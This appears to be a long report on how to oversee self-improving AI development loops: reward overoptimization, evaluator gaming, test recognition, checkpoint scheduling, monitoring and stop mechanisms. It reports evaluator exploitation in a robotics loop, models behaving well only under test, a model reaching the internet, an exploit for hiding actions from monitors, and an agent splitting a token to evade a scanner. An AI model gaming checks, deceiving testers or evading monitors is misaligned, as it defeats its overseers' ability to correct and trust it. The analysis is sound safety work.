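where V is the variance of each part. If the variances are equal, a candidate that scores 2 is really worth 1, and a candidate that scores 4 is worth 2. The overstatement has doubled, but true quality is still rising. If noise were the only problem, a long search would promise too much without doing any damage.

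Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that optimising too hard against a reward model does damage. A reward model is a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold reward.

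One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger n means a harder search. To measure how far this moves the answers away from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed

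R = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly it fades. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. The table illustrates this with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt, n | Distance d | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
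| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold reward had begun to fall, so the fall would not have triggered a halt criterion based on the proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then fitted new data for n up to 60,000.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was a sponge. Among 1,000, it was an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Even the gold model, which stood in for the truth, made mistakes, and the experiment could not measure the gap between that model's labels and what people want.

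### Why the stopping distance is hard to know

The formula suggests suspending optimisation when d reaches α/(2β). Software can calculate d without human labels, but fitting α and β requires the true reward at several distances, which the loop lacks.

A few early measurements would not be enough to determine the stopping distance. With α = 1, the true gain at d = 0.5 is 0.44 if β is 0.25 and 0.47 if β is 0.125. That difference would be easy to miss, but the stopping distance is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

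The coefficients also change with the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it, and they do not carry over between methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a different formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula again fitted well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. But a quadratic curve in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so even with good data, engineers could be unsure which formula to use for setting the stopping distance. Correcting for answer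 length, which reward models often overvalue, did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far optimisation can usefully go with a given amount of preference data. In their model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K allow a true gain of no more than

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

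where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy. More data helps slowly. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit on the gain by only 38%.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, though ln M itself explained 99.0%. All the labels came from a model, and no experiment trained the language model that wrote the answers. Using the formula as a stopping rule also requires a value for p, which nobody knows for a real task. With 1,000 comparisons, the limit on K is 7.6 if p is 1 and 3.0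 if p is 0.01. In best-of-n sampling, these limits correspond to 5,400 and 56 answers per prompt.

Distance is an imperfect guide to danger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a model could alter its behaviour substantially while the KL divergence stays small. There is also no simple formula for the distance d in a loop that edits code around a frozen model, like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

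### A robotics loop that fitted its evaluator

Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, shows the same thing happening in a loop that rewrites code. Coding agents tried to teach a simulated robot to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. The agents wrote the robot's programs and skills, and found and installed outside models. People could repair the parts of the harness that judged and informed the agents (the evaluators, tests, memory and description of the robot's hardware) but could not write skills. A proposed code change had to fix a recorded failure, then do well against the old version in new scenes and on a task the proposing agent had never seen.

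Over 123 rounds and several weeks, 57 changes passed. The robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task and all 256 attempts at a simpler cabinet task. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts to put an object in a sink, but in 9 of those 14 an intermediate step had failed, typically because the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in.

In the clearest case of exploitation, the evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the robot's arm. The agents' software learned to park the robot at that limit, and 276 recorded successes were at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. When the robot then tried to grasp the object, it could not reach it. Wang does not regard this as deliberate cheating, since the agents did what the evaluator rewarded.

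The tests also had too little power to tell good changes from bad ones. Twenty-two changes passed between rounds 40 and 65 although the new and old versions had done equally well in the new scenes. When Wang reran 36 comparisons in which the versions had differed, 16 of the differences disappeared. Late steps of the task got hardly any testing, because fewer than 3% of fridge attempts in the later part of the run completed the first four steps.

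People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every change the agents got accepted. Most of the repairs corrected what the agents had been told, what their memory recorded or what the tests rewarded. For example, the memory had recorded 88 proposals as failed code changes, although they contained requests for new models that nobody had tried. An agent then declined 15 times to work on one problem because its history showed that the request was already on file.

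This was a single run without a control group, and both the harness and the agents' underlying model changed along the way, so the results can't establish how much harm each fault did. Still, the run shows that accepted changes are a poor measure of progress. The loop accepted 33 changes in its first 59 rounds, but a rule that halted after ten accepted changes without a success on the fridge task would have stopped it in round 39. Refusals could also have triggered a halt, because an agent that declined to change a skill and explained why had often found a real fault in the harness.

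### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Better engineering can correct a badly drawn reach limit, but it cannot get around the proof in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate judges every possible candidate correctly. In the paper's model, the agents and the gate are all computer programs. The true score is 1 if a program eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the incumbent scores 0. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

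- If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1, so the gate has missed a real improvement.

A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in a list, instead of judging every candidate correctly, doesn't help, because the list can contain a candidate whose behavior depends on the gate's choice.

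If the number of candidates is capped and there are time limits on generating and running each one, the gate can try them all, which restores a guarantee. A candidate that runs the gate inside itself scores 0 because the gate takes longer than the candidate's time limit. Real loops usually have such limits, so the impossibility result matters less in practice than what the limits leave unmeasured.

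The paper gives an example without an adversary. An incumbent can solve all 20 tasks in a set, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 20. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another, which raises the measured score by one and lowers the true score by one. After ten updates, both scores are 10. Each update passed the gate correctly, because it raised the measured score, but the system lost half of its ability. Occasionally testing with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and a halt criterion could compare those results with the starting version's.

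### Runtime checks that stay silent

A program can also watch for its own failures with runtime checks, which are code that tests its assumptions while it runs. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied whether agents that improve a program also write trustworthy checks. The agents revised programs that played two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo) and a survival game (Craftax), managed a simulated online service, and compiled a daily report from the simulated applications in AppWorld. The loop kept a new version only if it performed the task better, so nothing rewarded good checks.

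Cao and colleagues then froze each program and changed its environment in ways that left the task possible. They counted a failure if the program kept less than half its original score, and a miss if its checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of the test episodes. They compared the checks with an outcome rule, which raises an alarm when successes fall below half their usual number, and with a general monitor that learns the normal range of many recorded quantities. The table gives results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

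| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | General monitor's alarms on changed but working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

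In one Seaquest program, a check confirmed that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. When the environment changed so that divers swam away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and reported no failure, even though rescues fell to zero.

The agents could have repaired most of these failures. When Codex was called back without being told what had changed, it fixed 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm in the repair experiment, and all 92 in the online service and AppWorld. In simulated ten-day deployments of Seaquest programs that failed after a change, the programs kept 35% of their normal value if the agent was never called, 46% if their own checks triggered the call and 81% if the general monitor did. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer while keeping the programs' own checks raised the 46% by only one percentage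 point.

Much of the problem came from the instructions. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the share of failures missed in new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. But three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

The exact miss rates are uncertain because the study had few independent programs outside Seaquest, and five of the environmental changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures. When both sources of uncertainty are included, only the AppWorld rate is clearly above one half. Even so, a high task score is not evidence that a program's checks work. Engineers who want to use such checks as a halt criterion should first plant faults and measure how many the checks miss.

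### When a model recognises a test

A capable model may be able to tell a test from real work, perhaps because the files are unusually tidy or the situation is implausible. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The self-referring candidate in *The Self-Improvement Problem* is an extreme case because its behaviour depends directly on the verdict.

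We can estimate the effect with the detector from the example loop, which catches 90% of harmful candidates and flags 1% of sound ones. A candidate has a 0.2% chance of being harmful before the test and a 0.02% chance if it passes. If half of the harmful candidates recognise the test and behave well during it, the detector catches only 45% of all harmful candidates, and one that passes has a 0.11% chance of being harmful. A pass then roughly halves the risk, although it appears to cut it by a factor of ten.

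Repeating the test helps little, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. Planted faults don't expose the problem either, unless they are also designed to stay inactive during tests. A patch that always switches off a security check behaves the same way in a test as in service, so a detector can catch every planted patch and still miss a model that behaves differently when tested. Selection may make this worse, since a loop will favour models that recognise tests if doing so raises their scores.

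A failure loses much less of its value than a pass does, since a model trying to look safe has no reason to fail. Engineers should therefore treat a failure as strong evidence even when they no longer trust a pass. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate an evaluator, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

### Four remedies and their limits

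The usual first defence is a protected evaluator, which candidates can neither read nor alter. It runs on a separate machine, and only people can change its code. This prevents tampering and makes the evaluator harder to study, but it also leaves any mistakes in the evaluator in place. The robot's software, for example, fitted the 0.85-metre limit without altering the evaluator. Secrecy also weakens with use because, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* notes, each acceptance or rejection helps the proposing software predict the next one. The example loop produces 100 such results a day.

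Fresh held-out tests avoid reusing data, but new tasks scored by the same faulty rule will have the same fault. They may also fail to exercise the part of the system that changed. In round 60 of the robotics study, five of six new test cases for grasping failed before the robot reached the grasp. A grasping change in round 118 won its comparisons in new scenes, including one on the held-out task, but the robot then failed all of its next 60 attempts because other steps still went wrong.

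Independent signals help if their errors differ from the evaluator's. Two monitors that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Monitors built from similar models or data are likely to share blind spots. The results of Cao and colleagues show two other limits. The outcome rule needs an outcome the program can observe, which AppWorld did not provide, and the general monitor often raised an alarm when the program was still working, a weakness that drift measures share. An independent signal should also stay out of the acceptance gate, or the loop will begin to select candidates that satisfy it. This can happen indirectly if reviewers discard every candidate that triggers the signal and restart the loop, so they should also correct the cause.

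Periodic human grounding means returning to human judgement at intervals and correcting the evaluator. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated what this could achieve in reinforcement learning. If people supply new labels for k equal stages of optimisation, each covering a distance d/k, the total gain is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The benefit over a single stage is βd ln k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after each update and that the distances can be added together. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. New labels leave α unchanged, so they do not remove the overstatement caused by noise.

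The impossibility result doesn't cover human judgement, because a person is not a program that must always return a verdict, but human judgement can still be inaccurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More labels from the same view would have rewarded the same behaviour, whereas a second camera or a touch sensor could have shown that the hand wasn't grasping the ball.

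## Where checkpoints go and how often they occur

People can correct a faulty evaluator only if the loop stops for review often enough and at useful points. A checkpoint early in the loop can prevent more harm than a later one, but reviewers have little evidence to judge by, because test results and logs are available only after the candidate has run.

### Six positions in the loop

The table follows a change from the planning of a run to its use outside the loop.

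| Checkpoint | What reviewers know by then | What a halt costs | Harm already possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The objective, the permitted changes and the incumbent's behaviour | A later start | None from this run |
| Before a candidate runs | Its code or settings, and its parent | A delay for one candidate | Anything the proposing agent did while writing it |
| After scoring | Its score and a log of its actions | A delay, with the cost of the test already spent | Anything the candidate could reach during the test |
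| Before adoption | How it compares with the incumbent | A later improvement | The same, but nothing builds on it yet |
| Before a larger training run | How smaller versions behave, and the trend as they grow | Idle machines and a delay to every later version | Faults in all versions adopted since the last review |
| Before wider access | Results for the finished system | Lost use or sales | Any harm from building and testing it |

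The evaluator and the permissions are easiest to correct before the run, when no results depend on them. In Wang's robotics experiment, correcting the evaluator's reach limit before the first round would have meant changing one number. But reviewers at this point have to predict what candidates will do.

Reviewers can read a candidate's code before it runs. At 15 minutes each, reading all 100 of the example loop's daily candidates would take 25 hours. If the example detector, which catches 90% of harmful changes and flags 1% of sound ones, can work from code alone, reviewers need to read only the candidates it flags, about 1.2 a day, which takes 18 minutes. This check comes too late to stop anything the proposing agent did while writing the code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent writes its child, so limits on file and network access have to cover writing as well as testing.

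Harm that can happen during a test calls for a barrier before the test and a monitor during it. An evaluator has to run a candidate to score it, and a candidate with network access can send data out or break into another machine during that run. Rejecting the candidate afterwards doesn't undo the harm. When OpenAI replayed the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, monitoring of the agents as they worked raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A checkpoint after scoring is useful for evidence that only a test can produce, such as an implausibly high score.

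A checkpoint before adoption works best against faults that cause damage by spreading to later versions. It also takes fairly little reviewer time. If the gate accepts 5% of candidates, reading only those takes 75 minutes a day, and the incumbent stays in service meanwhile. The loop can keep testing during the review, but the new candidates will descend from the old incumbent, so the loop may have to test them again if reviewers approve the change.

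Before a larger training run, reviewers have to predict the new system's abilities from smaller systems. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scale. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced, makes this kind of review a formal step. The developer writes a safety case using test results, transcripts and scaling laws (fitted curves that predict performance from training computation). The case must show that the next increase in scale won't cross a capability threshold, an ability level that requires stronger safeguards, before those safeguards are in place. An outside reviewer has to approve it. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the curves would not predict an ability that appears suddenly at larger scale.

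Halts before training begins can cause long delays. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Stopping work already under way can also cause delays. OpenAI's halt after a model got onto the internet in September lasted 11 days, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

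Access to a model usually widens in stages, and the first stage, internal deployment, can matter more than the public release. IT之家 notes that once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to more of the internet and the company's messages, code and infrastructure. A company that reviewed models only before public release would miss this step. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

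### Access to the next round of development

A checkpoint can also control when a new model may work on its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

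Suppose a new model appears every four months and starts work on its successor at once. Adding a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 11%, and adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 49% to 74%. The real slowdown would be smaller because the older model can keep working during the wait.

A waiting period also isn't a checkpoint unless someone has to complete a review before it ends. If the 14 days run out without one, the loop continues by default. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the further problem that safety and security research are exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies. Tools that help with both exempt and non-exempt work, such as a faster way to test models, are hard to classify.

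### Counting rounds, days, computation or events

Engineers can schedule checkpoints by the number of rounds, by elapsed time, by the computation used in training, or by events.

Scheduling reviews by number of cycles keeps the number of changes per review constant even if the loop speeds up. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, advised a review every 10 to 20 cycles. But cycles vary greatly in size, so the same number of cycles can carry very different risks.

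A calendar schedule is easy to staff, and its reviews catch changes outside the loop, such as a newly discovered way to attack its sandbox. But the schedule doesn't adjust to the loop's speed. If the example loop went from 100 candidates a day to 300, a weekly review would have to cover 2,100 candidates instead of 700.

The early company policies tied checkpoints to training computation, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that needs half the computation for the same result counts as a doubling. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, set the threshold at a fourfold increase.

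Both rules leave the longest gap between evaluations at the end of a run, when the model is most capable. Suppose a 100-day run adds effective compute at a steady rate and ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. The twofold rule requires evaluations on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, and the fourfold rule on days 25 and 100. The final gap is 50 days under the twofold rule and 75 under the fourfold rule.

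Training computation also doesn't measure improvements that need no training. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved while its model stayed frozen, so a rule based on training computation alone would never have triggered a review. Effective compute estimates could in principle include such gains, but this would require estimating how much extra training would produce the same improvement as each change to the harness. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

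Event-based checkpoints can respond to such changes. The 2023 framework also required an evaluation after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better way to prompt a model and now expect the next model's cyber abilities to reach the highest risk level within six months. OpenAI therefore stops developing that next model until it has adequate safeguards. Events can also come from the run itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misbehaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning and using the counts to help decide whether a run should continue or change.

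An event-based checkpoint fails without warning if the monitor misses the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. A fixed schedule provides a backup. METR's template combines the two by requiring evaluations after a fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months.

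### What current policies require

Current rules depend more on what a model can do and where it will run. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been revising since August 2026, uses two capability levels. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if no one plans to release it, which moves the checkpoint into training. Since August, OpenAI has also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its more capable models.

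Compute still helps determine which models a policy covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for models under the European Union's AI Act, relies on that law's compute thresholds. Under the framework, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, which is a weaker commitment than a fixed interval.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies. Nine covered how often to evaluate models, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven covered both. Nvidia's policy had halt conditions but no evaluation frequency, so it didn't limit how long the company could take to notice that it had met one. The comparison predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026.

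### The longest safe gap

If engineers know how fast an ability is growing, they can calculate how long they can safely wait between tests of it. Suppose the halt criterion is a certain level of ability, and existing safeguards remain adequate until ability reaches m times that level. This factor m is the safety margin. In the worst case, one checkpoint finds the model just below the halt level and lets work continue. The next comes g months later, and testing and reacting take another r months. If ability doubles every T months, it has by then grown by a factor of

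2<sup>(g + r)/T</sup>.

This must not exceed m, so the longest safe gap is

g = T log<sub>2</sub> m − r.

With a doubling time T of 4 months and a margin m of 1.5, T log<sub>2</sub> m is 2.3 months. If testing and reacting take a month, the checkpoints can be at most 1.3 months apart. If testing and reacting take longer than 2.3 months, no schedule is safe unless training stops during the tests or stronger safeguards widen the margin.

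At this rate, the six-month limit in METR's template would require a much larger margin. The template also allows four weeks from the start of an evaluation to confirm that security is adequate before development must halt. Together, these periods last nearly seven months, in which ability would grow by a factor of 3.3. The rate may be different for the companies the template addresses, which are behind the most capable developers.

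The four-month figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and describes the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It does not measure danger, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long might be far more than twice as likely to succeed at a particular cyberattack, or no more likely at all. The calculation should use the growth rate of the ability that the safeguards are meant to contain.

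That rate can also change. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that AI could dramatically speed up its own development, perhaps just as very dangerous abilities emerge, and advises companies to track the pace of progress. If the doubling time fell from 4 months to 2, the longest safe gap between checkpoints would fall from 1.3 months to about 5 days, because testing and reacting would still take a month.

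Errors in the test have a similar effect. If a test can understate ability by 20%, a margin of 1.5 is effectively 1.2, and the gap shrinks to less than two days. The formula also assumes smooth growth, so it doesn't protect against a sudden jump, such as one from a new prompting technique.

### The cheapest review interval

Ordinary faults call for a different calculation, which weighs the cost of reviews against the damage that builds up between them. Let c be the cost of one review, λ the number of undetected harmful changes per round, and h the loss for each round in which such a change remains in place. If people review the loop every k rounds, a fault lasts for k/2 rounds on average before they find it. The cost per round is then

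c/k + λhk/2.

The first term falls as reviews become rarer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

k = √(2c / (λh)).

In the example loop, 2 of every 1,000 candidates are harmful and the detector misses a tenth of those. Assuming the acceptance gate lets all the missed ones through, λ is 0.0002. If a review takes 4 hours and each affected round takes 4 hours to repair, k is 100 rounds, or one review a day. Reviews and repairs then take an average of 4 hours each per day.

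If each affected round loses 100 hours instead, k falls only to 20. The loss is 25 times as large, but reviews become only five times as frequent because their frequency grows with the square root of the loss. Even with the best schedule, the total time lost rises to 40 hours a day, so it may be worth improving the detector as well. Halving the number of faults it misses would save about 12 hours a day.

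John Young derived a rule of the same form in 1974 for saving the state of a computer during a long calculation. The interval between saves is √(2CM), where C is the time it takes to save and M is the average time between crashes. A machine that takes 5 minutes to save and crashes once a day should save every two hours. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, which is half an interval on average. The average loss is the same for a fault in a development loop, although the fault, unlike a crash, stays hidden until the next review.

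The estimates don't have to be precise. The best interval depends on the square root of λ, so an estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval twice or half as long as it should be, which raises the overhead by only 25%.

The formula's more important assumptions are that faults are rare and arrive at a steady rate, and that every review finds any fault present. If a review finds each fault only half the time, independently of earlier reviews, the average fault lasts three times as long, and the best interval in the first example falls from 100 rounds to 58. Less reliable reviews should therefore be more frequent. The review cost c should include only the work that each review repeats, such as running a standard set of tests. It should exclude the time spent reading accepted changes, because that total is the same however often people do it.

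The formula also works only if the loss grows in proportion to the number of affected rounds. Some harms, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, happen all at once, and a review the next morning can't prevent them. These harms need a barrier or an immediate halt. A loop may also need several schedules, such as a daily review of adopted code and a monthly test for dangerous abilities.

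### Descendants, archives and parallel workers

In a population, the loss can grow much faster than the number of rounds. For example, population-based training might use 40 copies of a network, with software that periodically compares them and replaces the worst eight with random choices from the best eight. If one copy has a hidden fault that raises its score, and it and its descendants stay at the top, the number of faulty copies doubles on average at each comparison until it reaches eight. After that, all the replacements are faulty, so eight more join each time, and the fault is in every copy after seven comparisons in total.

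Reviewers who arrive later than that will find no clean copy in the population and will need a saved state from before the fault. After three comparisons, 32 clean copies remain, but reviewers need a lineage record to identify them. This record lists each version's parent, its changes, the tests it passed and the version of the evaluator that scored it.

When a candidate comes under suspicion, the loop should quarantine it and all its descendants. It should stop running them, not select them as parents, and keep their files for examination. Unrelated branches can continue unless the suspicion extends to something they share, such as the evaluator or the sandbox. If the suspect agent wrote a descendant's code, as happens in the Darwin Gödel Machine, that descendant should stay in quarantine even if a later edit removed the suspicious code, because the agent could have made other harmful changes.

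Lineage doesn't record everything that versions pass on to each other. Agents may also share notes, logs or a memory of past attempts, and in Wang's robotics study, incorrect records led an agent to stop working on a problem. The loop therefore needs to record which versions read which shared files. If a suspect candidate wrote a note, every version that later read it needs checking, even those on other branches.

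Quarantine can also distort the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with few children. If a clean agent's quarantined children still count toward its total, the search will select that agent too rarely, so the software should recalculate the selection weights without them.

Parallel workers make it harder to stop everything at once. A scheduler that stops handing out jobs does not stop those already running. If 20 workers check for a halt only between five-minute experiments, all 20 can finish their current experiments after the halt is ordered. IT之家 describes a more direct arrangement at OpenAI, where the stop control is in the infrastructure that produces model output and doesn't depend on shutdown code in each research job.

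A worker that started before the halt might return a candidate descended from a suspect version after reviewers have removed that version from the archive. One precaution is to label each job with a run number that increases with every halt. The loop then holds any result with an old number for review.

### How far back to return

Returning to the last version before the alarm is often not enough, because the fault may have begun much earlier. In the network connection example, a cumulative-sum detector with its level at 6.9 halts about 69 rounds after the change. The last round in which its running total was zero gives a rough estimate of when the fault began, so engineers should start with a saved state from before that round.

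If developers have a test that reliably reveals a fault, they can search for its origin by repeatedly halving the range of saved versions. They test the version midway between one known to be sound and one known to be faulty, then repeat with the half where the fault first appeared. With 100 saved versions in a line of descent, this takes at most seven tests. The method can fail if the fault comes and goes, or if the software behaves differently when tested.

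How long to keep saved states depends on how long a fault might go unnoticed. If each daily review independently finds a fault half the time, about 3% of faults will survive five reviews, so five days of saved states would be enough for the other 97%. But if every review is prone to missing the same kind of fault, that fault can go unnoticed indefinitely, so engineers should also keep some much older versions, including the one from before the run began.

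Returning to an earlier checkpoint discards good changes along with bad ones. If the example loop adopts five changes a day, going back three days removes about 15. Engineers can sometimes remove a single patch from code and keep the later ones, but they can't subtract one update from a network's weights, because every later update built on it. The loop can resubmit good changes from the discarded period if the suspect version did not write them. Each has to pass the acceptance gate again, since a change that helped the discarded version may not help the restored one.

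After a rollback, the search may find the same harmful change again if that change raises the score. Before restarting the loop, engineers need to correct whatever rewarded or permitted the change, and they should add it to the planted faults that test the detector. They should also keep the error-budget record and the incident log outside the saved state so that a rollback doesn't erase them.

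## Human review and the decision to resume

After a rollback, the loop has a clean version to start from but stays halted until someone decides to resume it. OpenAI has published enough about its practice for readers to follow an alarm from detection to that decision.

### From alarm to pause

In September 2026, a model in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

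NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) describes how OpenAI's software filters cases before a person sees them. For most models, classifiers that use little compute first scan internal activity. Frontier reinforcement learning runs go straight to a reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer model finds signs of deception or unauthorised action, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code in isolation to check the evidence.

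The classifiers can miss kinds of misbehaviour they were not trained to find, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. An action that the classifiers never flag would have to occur 59 times to have a 95% chance of appearing in that sample.

On frontier runs, the reviewer model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving to checks no more than 30 minutes apart. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that a serious alert is false. With checks 30 minutes apart, up to about 90 minutes could pass between an action and the pause. The example loop would test six more candidates in that time.

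Half an hour is often too short to prove that an agent did no harm, so teams that interpret "conclusively" strictly will pause many harmless runs. OpenAI does not specify which team decides if the three teams disagree. Letting any one of them order a pause would be safest, because the research team has the most to lose from a pause.

The August rule works only if someone responds. Under guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. But a responder could acknowledge the alert after two minutes and then investigate for a day while the run continued, so the 30-minute limit on deciding what to do is still necessary.

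Since November, stop orders have gone through a central service called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop order, the software refuses the job's requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, so the failure cannot leave models running unchecked.

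The underlying research process may keep running after the model is cut off, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A script that an agent launched before the cutoff could still be copying files, so responders also need to be able to end processes and close network connections.

### What responders see and what monitoring costs

Responders need to know what triggered the alert, and they need the agent's full transcript, the network logs, and the candidate's code and parent. They should read some of this material directly, since an investigating agent's summary may omit the important step. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. This also prevents agents from editing the transcripts to hide what they did.

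The transcript includes the model's stated reasoning, which can reveal what the model was trying to do. In one case OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked an agent from using an access token. The agent split the token into two disguised fragments, rejoined them when its code ran, and openly stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that stated reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. One such precaution in the guidelines is keeping the reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training doesn't reward a model for making its reasoning look harmless.

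OpenAI puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computation monitored, though it varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computation it monitors. If it monitored half of all its model use, the overhead would be 10% of the total.

### Permission to continue a training run

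The September guidelines require a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. It must cover what the training teaches the model, how the company contains the model and how it monitors it. As 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process, it has four steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
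3. The training team responds to the dissent.
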